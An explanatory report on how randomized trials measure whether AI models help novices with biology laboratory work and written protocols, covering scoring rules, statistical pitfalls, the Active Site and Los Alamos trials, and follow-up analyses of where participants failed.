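Such trials were uncommon among AI companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed this one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The list did not include the GPT-4 trial that OpenAI had published the year before.

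Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with more qualified participants, biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders used a 96-point rubric and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The control arm had six people. The table shows the results for participants who had a Claude model and for the AI working alone.

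| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control arm, but their best protocol still had two critical failures, and nobody in the trial wrote a complete one. The model did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, though five runs are too few to establish a difference of 0.3 failures. Similarly, the best models outscored novices in the question-answering trial.

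Opus 4.6 and the older Opus 4.5 were tested in different trials, so comparing them is much less reliable than comparing arms of the same trial, especially with ten people in each group. The people using Opus 4.5 were in the earlier trial, which had its own control arm of 11, and they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. It is therefore uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful, as the table seems to show.

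The same card describes another trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists all used Mythos Preview to write a more open-ended plan, with no control arm. Outside experts read each plan and judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan would work. They rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The experts couldn't see what the same person would have written without AI, so they could only estimate the uplift.

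Anthropic has since shifted its focus further from novices. In June 2026, it judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as a significant help to people with basic technical training. The company therefore concentrates on whether its models can replace or speed up experts. The review urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

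### How graders turn a text into marks

The results of all these trials depend on what earns marks. Suppose a rubric for sourdough recipes awards 20 points, one for each correct detail. A recipe that leaves out the starter, which makes the dough rise, might score 19 but would never produce a proper loaf. Points measure how much of the necessary information a text contains, not the chance that someone could follow it successfully. Anthropic's separate count of critical failures partly solves this problem, because good detail elsewhere in a plan can't offset a fatal error.

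Mouton and colleagues scored each plan for biology and for operations, then took the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The geometric mean gives more weight to the lower score, which makes sense when both parts of a plan have to work.

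OpenAI's rule was stricter still, giving no marks for any step after a missed one. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule is reasonable for estimating who would succeed, but it discards most of the information about what participants knew. Walsh also recommends comparing why plans failed, because two plans with the same low score may have different faults, and an AI might be able to correct only one of them.

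Graders may also favour one arm if they know who had AI. OpenAI hid this from its graders, but the text can reveal it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, written responses from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. The researchers concluded that many of these responses included model-written text. A grader who recognises the style could unintentionally mark the response more generously or more harshly.

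Longer answers can score higher even when the grader is fair. OpenAI also marked answers for completeness, and participants with GPT-4 scored higher by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students, though neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI suggested that this might reflect what people wrote down more than what they had found. Language models list details freely, while a person using a search engine may find a detail, recognise that it matters and still not record it. That person might remember the detail in the laboratory, while someone who pasted it into an answer might not understand it, so a participant can score well on a written answer and still fail at the procedure. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they give participants the possible answers, which they would not have in real work.

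Graders may also change their scores after discussing a plan. In the RAND study, specialists scored each plan, discussed their reasons, and scored it again. The discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference in scores between plans written with and without AI. An extra team of people highly experienced with language models received the study's top score, 5.24, but only four specialists graded its plan and they skipped the discussion, so part of the team's lead may have come from this difference in grading.

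Anthropic stresses that a significant gap would remain between writing a protocol that earns full marks and getting a successful result from the physical work, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

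## Trials that score laboratory work done by hand

To measure how much AI helps with physical laboratory work, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory and score what they produce. Few have done this, and most of their trials had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest such trial published by February 2026. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The AI evaluation organisation METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author on the paper, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026).

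### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science, which means many knew some biology but were new to the laboratory. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The control arm could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read but not post on discussion forums. The researchers blocked AI tools and messaging apps. The AI arm had the same internet access, plus all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including two that came out during the trial.

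There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular genetic molecule a sample contains

The researchers treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks because they represent the main laboratory skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. They worked alone, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

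Before participants started, the researchers publicly registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks. Pre-registration prevents researchers from picking the most flattering measure after seeing the results. The scorers didn't know which arm each sample came from. Participants used code names, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two arms together. Blinding works better for laboratory samples than for written answers, where a chatbot's writing style can reveal who had AI.

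After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one. They did not yet know which results belonged to which arm, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either.

### Who finished

Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed all three core tasks. The table shows this outcome and the results for each task. A risk ratio above 1 means the AI arm did better.

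| Outcome | AI arm (of 77) | Control arm (of 76) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
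| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. For the final outcome, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished, so two more finishers in the AI arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Many experts had expected AI to help more, but the result is weak evidence that it made no difference.

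Success was concentrated in a few participants who did well at several tasks. Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains the small number of finishers by treating the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. That would be true if success at one task were unrelated to success at another. But multiplying the rates in the table predicts only one or two finishers in the AI arm, where there were four, and about one in the control arm, where there were five. Success was concentrated partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Ability probably mattered too, since people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

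The rule about cell culture also complicates the result for virus production, because more people in the AI arm became eligible to try it. If everyone who succeeded at virus production had first completed cell culture, as the rules required, then 14 of 53 eligible people succeeded in the AI arm (26%) and 9 of 42 in the control arm (21%). The ratio is then about 1.2, compared with 1.54 in the table. Some of the apparent benefit in virus production may therefore have come from help with cell culture. Even the smaller ratio is hard to interpret, because random assignment alone did not determine who was eligible in each arm.

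Completing all three core tasks was also easier than carrying out a complete project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately, so participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next. The nine participants who finished therefore did not show that they could set up a laboratory or carry out a project from start to finish.

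### Everyone assigned, or only those who attended

Cell culture had the largest difference in percentage points, but whether that difference is statistically significant depends on whom the analysis includes. The researchers' main analysis was an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone assigned to an arm, even people who soon stopped coming. They also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the study plan, in this case by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finishing all five tasks early. Each arm had 64 such people.

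| Cell culture | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Those who attended | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The p-value in the second row is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the AI arm has no more successes there than in the first row, and it leads by 11 people in both. The second row leaves out the people with poor attendance, most of whom had failed, so the same lead is measured among fewer participants.

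The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests, which are more common, can also detect harm and would give p-values about twice as large. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involved a distinct skill. OpenAI did correct for multiple comparisons in its 2024 trial of written answers, so the two trials' significance tests are not equally strict.

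Leaving people who quit out of the analysis can create a false effect. Suppose 100 bakers have an AI and 100 don't, and 30 in each group can bake a good loaf. The AI doesn't help, and 40 of the weakest bakers in its group find it so irritating that they give up. Among those who stay, 30 of 60 succeed with the AI (50%), compared with 30 of 100 without it (30%). The AI seems to help only because the 40 who quit, who would have failed anyway, are no longer counted. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but dropping people later can undo this.

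Such a large distortion is unlikely in the Active Site trial, because the per-protocol analysis excluded 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other. People may still have left the two arms for different reasons. The per-protocol result helps estimate how AI affects people who persist, but the analysis of everyone assigned is the safer test of whether AI caused the difference.

The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture sooner. Because many people never finished, the researchers estimated how many of the first 53 days an average participant in each arm spent without having succeeded. The estimate was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the control arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1). The measure improves both when more people succeed and when they succeed faster, so the difference partly reflects the AI arm's higher success rate.

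People in the AI arm needed a median of three attempts at cell culture, compared with four in the control arm. For micropipetting, the median was five attempts in the AI arm and eight in the control arm. The researchers found no clear time savings in cloning, virus production or RNA quantification.

### Scoring the steps along the way

If a trial scores only the final outcome, someone who fails at the last step gets the same score as someone who never starts. When almost everyone fails, these scores leave out most of what happened. The Active Site researchers recorded partial progress in two ways.

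Each task had one pre-registered milestone, an easier standard than full success. The table shows how many people reached each milestone and how many fully succeeded in the four tasks after micropipetting.

| Task | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm | Final, AI arm | Final, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
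| RNA quantification | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The AI arm did better on three of the four milestones, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Most milestones came late in a task, so they still could not distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had done almost nothing.

The researchers therefore also divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, seven for cloning and five for each of the others, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. The share of participants who got that far was larger in the AI arm for every step except the last step of cloning.

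A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches step five has also passed steps one to four. An early lead therefore tends to carry forward. Suppose 70 of 100 bakers with an AI start a recipe, compared with 60 of 100 without it, and both groups then lose the same proportion of people at each step. The AI group will lead at every step, even though the AI only got more people to start.

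Early steps also made up much of the Active Site scale, where ten of the 22 steps record only that someone had started a task or requested materials for it. Starting is hard for a novice with no instructions, who has to work out what approach to take and what to ask for. AI may well have helped novices start, which is different from helping them with the work at the bench.

#### What an ordinal regression estimates

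The researchers summarised progress through each task with an ordinal regression, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For example, getting from step three to step four may be much harder than getting from step two to step three, but an average step number would treat the two gaps as equal.

The model compares the two arms' odds of getting at least as far as a given step, and produces one odds ratio for the whole task. If the odds ratio is 1.5 and half the control arm reaches step three, the odds of reaching it are 1 in the control arm and 1.5 in the AI arm, so 60% of the AI arm gets that far. If only 10% of the control arm reaches the last step, the odds are 0.111 in the control arm and 0.167 in the AI arm, so about 14% of the AI arm reaches it. The same odds ratio therefore corresponds to ten more people in every hundred reaching step three,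 but only about four more reaching the last step.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of the four tasks and calculated the probability that the odds ratio was above 1, meaning that AI helped people get further. The probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%. For the task with the lowest probability, there was still a 19% chance that AI made no difference or hindered people.

The model gains precision by using data from every participant, including those who never came near finishing, but it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step. Cloning doesn't fit this assumption well, because the AI arm led at the first six steps and fell behind at the seventh. A single odds ratio averages over that reversal and could give the impression that AI made success at cloning more likely, when fewer people in the AI arm succeeded.

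#### How a lead can disappear

In cloning, 22 people in the AI arm reached the milestone and 12 of them finished. In the control arm, 18 reached it and 14 finished. The AI arm's lead at the milestone and deficit at the end could easily be due to chance. But AI may also have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, and they were then more likely to struggle with the remaining steps.

The researchers argue that progress matters even when it doesn't lead to success, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is reasonable if those people only need more time. A ninth week might have turned some of the AI arm's partial progress into completed tasks. But some people may be stuck at a step they couldn't pass even with more time.

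A trial can also record a step as complete when the work behind it is wrong. People in the AI arm submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than people in the control arm, but the two arms got the request right at similar rates. The researchers had credited 56 people in the AI arm with requesting the correct materials, but Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 of them went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

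Whether AI seems to help with a step can also depend on where researchers set the pass mark. In the virus production task, 14 people in the AI arm met the final standard but only 10 reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. The two measured different properties of the sample, and the researchers had lowered the final standard but not the milestone. The arms were level on the original milestone. When the researchers later divided the task into steps, they used a much lower threshold for the property the milestone measured, and the AI arm came out ahead.

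The final outcome matters most when judging whether novices can carry out a procedure, since an almost finished product may be useless. Step scores are better for detecting an effect of AI and finding where in the procedure it occurs. In this trial, they suggest that AI helped people start and get further. A pooled analysis of all five tasks also estimated a modest benefit, although it could not rule out the possibility of no benefit.

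### How the participants used the AI

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over the whole trial. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the total, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%.

About 60% of the AI arm uploaded at least one image for a model to analyse. Photographs could matter a great deal in this work, since a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. The other 40% apparently never tried it, which METR gives as an example of people being slow to learn how to get the most from AI. The 40% figure may be too high, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

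The AI arm made fewer internet searches than the control arm and spent more time with AI than with any single website. Yet when asked at the end which resources had been helpful, participants in both arms named YouTube most often, and in the AI arm it came ahead of every individual model. This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because people who found it helpful could divide their answers among several models, while YouTube had no close rival. Still, video has an obvious advantage for laboratory work because it can show things that text conveys badly, such as how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

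Video may also help explain why 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected novices to find this task hard because it requires tacit knowledge, which people usually learn from an experienced colleague. Some novices still learned it from a screen, at least to the standard the trial required. Cell culture was also the task where AI showed the clearest benefit.

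Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers concluded that the AI arm had run into the limits of the models, not just harder work. For example, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got wrong advice about cloning. Participants' opinions of AI are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because people in the AI arm couldn't observe how they would have done without it, and people in the control arm were judging a tool they didn't have.

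People who used AI more did not clearly do better. For cell culture, heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For the number of images uploaded, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). The researchers saw this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use leads to more success, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Participants also chose how much to use the AI, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are growing well, so useful advice could appear to have no effect.

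Contamination seems to have been minor. In the control arm, 65 people reported never using AI during the study, two reported using it once, two reported using it occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using it did not change any of the conclusions.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Active Site's participants had nobody to ask for help when they got stuck, but staff did help participants in an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes this pilot study, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and participants had to complete each day's work before going on to the next.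 Those who failed could try once more.

| Measure | Internet only (of 5) | Internet and AI (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one, first attempt | 4 | 5 |
| Completed day two, first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed day three, first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Protein confirmed by the final test | 2 | 3 |

On the first attempt, three people succeeded with AI and one succeeded without it. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because if it made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI arm about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the gap shrank to one person.

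The last row matters because one person in each arm completed all three days but produced no protein that the final test could detect. The daily checks mostly recorded whether the bacteria had grown, and bacteria can grow well without making the intended product. As in the Active Site trial, participants could pass the intermediate checks and still fail.

The researchers helped participants who said they were stuck, for instance by suggesting how to write another prompt, though they tried not to reveal the next step. They also gave brief guidance before second attempts. This let them observe more of the procedure, but it meant that both groups had access to an expert, so the study did not compare the internet alone with the internet plus AI. An expert's hints probably help people without an AI more, so the study may have understated the uplift from AI. The researchers warn against treating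 the control group's success rate as a true baseline.

In an earlier version of the study, volunteers could talk to a model and show it their work on video. Most found this distracting and went back to text. The model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down. The Active Site participants later rated YouTube highly, so the trouble was probably with these early tools and not with video as a way of learning.

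#### The case for measuring at many points

The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. If the procedure were baking sourdough, a baker whose dough didn't rise would receive risen dough and go on to shaping. This differs from the step scoring in the Active Site trial, where most people never reached the later steps of a task.

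Dividing the procedure into segments shows which part people fail and lets everyone attempt every part. In the pilot, only one person in the control group reached day three on the first attempt, so the results for that day, one out of one against three out of three, are almost no evidence of whether AI helps with it. If all ten had started day three with suitable material, the researchers could have compared five people with five and kept the benefit of random assignment, because nobody would have dropped out before then.

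Testing a procedure in segments doesn't show whether someone could complete all of it. A novice who passes each part with fresh materials might still fail the whole procedure because small errors build up from one part to the next. To find out, a study would need to have participants attempt the complete procedure separately.

Within each segment, the researchers want studies to record the number and type of mistakes as well as success or failure. They prefer instrument readings to an observer's opinion, and they would give observations of how people use the AI the same weight as the numerical results. They recommend a task that very few people can complete without AI, since a task that most of the control arm can do leaves little room for improvement. But a task can also be too hard. Very few people in either arm of the Active Site trial finished its core tasks, which left almost as little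 to compare.

The researchers also argue that formal tests of significance don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because those differences are the reason for assigning people at random and in large numbers. Detailed observation can suggest how AI helps or misleads someone, as it did with the red button, but with five people per group it can't show how well they would have done without AI. Researchers can use both approaches, as the Active Site trial did by combining a pre-registered test with step scores and records of AI use.

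### Newer models and other laboratory studies

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes internal studies in which novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't give the number of participants, success rates or results for a control arm, although its findings sound more encouraging than Active Site's. Without control results, readers can't tell how much the model helped, and 55% of Active Site's control arm managed cell culture without AI. Success may also have led to heavier use, since people whose experiments are going well have more steps to ask about.

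The same publication reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI does not report that these non-experts carried out the protocols they wrote. AISI also commissioned RAND's trial of 157 people, which is about as large as Active Site's but concerned computer security.

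The models in the Active Site trial date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best available. METR says four new frontier models came out during the trial, and it proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Companies would continue to use quicker tests for each new model, and the trials would show whether those tests were still a good guide to what people could do. The Los Alamos researchers suggest a similar combination, using a large trial to find where AI helps and then building quick tests around those points.

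Finding skilled staff, particularly people who can organise a laboratory for 153 beginners, may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that two of the question sets novices answered on paper, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create, so the $1.9 million trial falls between them. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another model for participants to use is fairly easy. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

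## Finding the step at which the help failed

An AI can score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge and still make little difference to a novice at the bench, as in the Active Site trial. There are at least four possible explanations. The AI's advice may be wrong. The novice may ask badly, perhaps by leaving out a relevant fact. The novice may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Or the novice may lack the manual skill to carry out good advice.

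Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot for help with sourdough and the loaf comes out flat. A trial that scores only the loaf can't show why. The chatbot may have given the wrong rising time, or the beginner may not have mentioned that the kitchen was cold. The chatbot may have suggested three remedies, and the beginner may have picked the wrong one. Or the beginner may have known how to shape the dough but torn it anyway.

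Knowing the cause helps predict what a better AI would change. A more accurate model would give the right rising time, and follow-up questions about the kitchen could make up for a novice's poor question. Neither would help much with clumsy hands. The cause also affects which safeguards are worth having. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes the view of Rodriguez and colleagues that if tacit knowledge really is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on the misuse of outside laboratories.

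*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says the main barrier for untrained people in biology is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives more weight to whether novices can ask a model the right questions and judge its answers. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert using a model can spot a bad answer and knows what to ask next, while a novice may not be able to do either.

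Elicitation means getting the best help an AI can give, and the Active Site participants had little preparation for it. Their four-hour course covered general advice on writing prompts, with no examples from the tasks ahead. The researchers suggest that using the models well may take more skill than the participants had. However, they found no significant evidence that AI gave more help with cell culture to people who had more experience with language models (p = 0.12). They also reported that models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, so several explanations could be true at once.

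### Following 77 people through one task

After the trial, METR asked how researchers could search hundreds of pages of records for the models' mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues published an attempt to do this in November 2026, which was a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They reconstructed what participants had done and when, read the participants' conversations with the models, and checked their laboratory notebooks.

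The researchers concentrated on a selection step in the molecular cloning task. Participants did this step on a computer before starting the bench work, and had to pick the right materials from a larger set and choose a suitable method. It took no manual skill, but everything afterwards depended on it, and the researchers expected a model to get it right if it had enough context. The outcome was also fairly easy to check, because participants had written down what they used.

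The researchers counted what each person in the AI arm had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right selection | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Twenty-seven people failed at the selection step, more than at any other stage. Another 17 failed at the bench work, but only 29 had reached it with a selection and method that could have worked, so the failure rate was higher there.

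### How a lenient score moves the blame

The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which made the selection step look easy. But a request counted as correct if it included the right materials, even alongside wrong ones. Many people had asked for several materials and then used the wrong combination, so a correct request didn't show that they knew which ones to use.

If 56 people made the right selection and 12 completed the task, the success rate at the bench was 12/56, or about 21%. Under the stricter count, 29 people made the right selection, so the same 12 successes give a rate of 12/29, or about 41%. The table shows the step at which the other 65 people failed under each count.

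| Where they failed | Original count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong selection | 4 | 27 |
| Right selection, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Bench work | 44 | 17 |

Under the original scoring, 44 of the 65 failures (68%) were in the bench work, compared with 17 (26%) under the stricter scoring. Someone wrongly scored as passing a step usually fails at a later one, and the failure is counted there. Here, the original scoring made a wrong choice of materials look like a lack of manual skill.

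A strict score can also attribute a failure to the wrong step. Rodriguez and colleagues used each person's last attempt, so someone who first selected correctly, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong selection would count as a selection failure. Using the last attempt is still reasonable, since it reflects what people believed after all the help they had received.

The paper notes that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, so it says only that the success rate for the bench work could be "as high as 41%". The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others would probably have done worse than 41% even with the right materials. Of those 29, 17 still didn't complete the task. Some may have needed more time, but a lack of manual skill was probably an obstacle for many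 of them.

The counts show where people failed, but not why. A participant could have made a wrong selection because the model gave wrong advice or lacked information, or because the participant ignored good advice. The conversations are more informative about the cause, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift in the trial.

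That conclusion is plausible, but these counts cover only the AI arm. Fourteen people in the control arm completed the cloning task without AI. To find out whether AI made the selection step easier or harder, researchers would need to apply the stricter count to both arms. In the original trial, the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but a request that included the right materials among several wrong ones is weak evidence of what a participant went on to use.

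### A task with no manual work

Researchers can rule out poor manual skill as the cause of failure by choosing a task that needs none. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide how urgently to seek care and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

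The models did well when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. The table shows what happened to the correct information between the model and the participant's answer.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model working alone from the full description | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

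The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using AI (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in their decisions about how urgently to seek care.

The drop between the first and second rows has at least two causes. First, users began with only part of the necessary information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Second, the model's advice was inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of dangerous headache in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

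A further drop occurred after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

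Some people tried to check the advice. One person seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. This is a sensible way to test a doctor's guess, but it gives the model less information. Two others appear to have trusted the model because it seemed human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". In a few conversations, people steered the model away from a mistake.

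Bean and colleagues therefore found evidence of wrong advice, poor questions and poor judgment in a single study, on a task that involved no manual work. The size of these problems may be different in a laboratory. The participants earned £2.25 each for acting out someone else's symptoms, whereas Active Site's novices spent eight weeks on their tasks and could see their own results. The models also date from 2024. But the study shows that users can miss the right answer even when the model can produce it, and even after the model has given it to them.

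### Newer models and poorly written prompts

A model that needs a well-written question will help an expert more than a novice. Its benchmark score may be a poor guide to how much it helps novices, because benchmark questions are usually complete and precise. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoided several of the mid-2025 models' mistakes and handled low-quality prompts much more reliably. They conclude, in a passage Turner quotes, that the models in the trial gave less help than a text-based source could give in 2026.

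The quality of the question matters outside biology too. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of financial advice from language models. People who knew little about finance included less information about their situation in their prompts and received less personalised advice. Following that advice left simulated users nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. People new to language models also got worse results. The people who most need help may therefore be the least able to ask for it, which matters less if the model can work with a vague question or ask for the missing details.

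Newer models appear to reduce two of the four problems, wrong advice and sensitivity to bad questions, but it is unclear how much this would raise novices' success. Researchers can put an old problem to a newer model and mark the reply, but nobody acts on that reply. In a live trial, a better first answer would change the participant's next question, and the participant would still have to recognise the advice as good, follow it and do the bench work.

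The cloning counts illustrate how much depends on those later stages. Suppose a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right selection and method. If 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, giving a risk ratio of about 1.8 against the control arm's 14 of 76. But if the 31 people who had originally chosen wrongly had all failed at the bench, there would still have been 12 successes and a risk ratio of about 0.85. Better selection advice alone could have led to either result. This calculation leaves out that a better model might also get more people to start or help them with the bench work.

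Simulated participants don't solve the problem. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with a language model playing the patient and consulting another model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. How well they did this in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did, and the relationship was weak for choosing how urgently to seek care. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For nearly every combination of model and scenario, they were either right about how urgently to seek care in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten.

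Replaying real participants' prompts is probably more realistic than simulating the whole conversation, because it preserves their vague wording and omissions. A replay is good evidence about the quality of advice, but measuring uplift would still take a new trial in which people used the newer models.

### What tutor logs show about asking for help

Tutoring researchers were studying how people ask for help long before chatbots existed. Their programs record each hint request, each attempt at a step and the time between these actions. These records show that many students use hints in ways the designers didn't intend.

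Some students want only the answer. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click through hints too quickly to read them, stop at the last one and enter what it tells them to. In one unit of a geometry tutor, Vincent Aleven and colleagues (2006) classed 36% of students' actions as abuse of the hints. When they counted a rapid series of requests as a single action, the figure fell to 14%. Five quick clicks to reach the last hint count as five abusive actions under the first rule but one under the second. As with the requests for cloning materials, the result depends heavily on the counting rule.

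Clicking through hints is one form of "gaming the system", which means exploiting a program's feedback to get correct answers and move on. According to *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, between 10% and 40% of students in the tutoring systems studied did this at least some of the time. Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that gaming was much more strongly associated with reduced learning than any other off-task behaviour in the classrooms they observed. How often students gamed the system correlated with their final test scores as strongly as their prior knowledge of the subject did.

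Baker and colleagues' finding makes gaming a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that gaming caused the lower scores. Students may click through hints because they are already lost, and would have learned little anyway.

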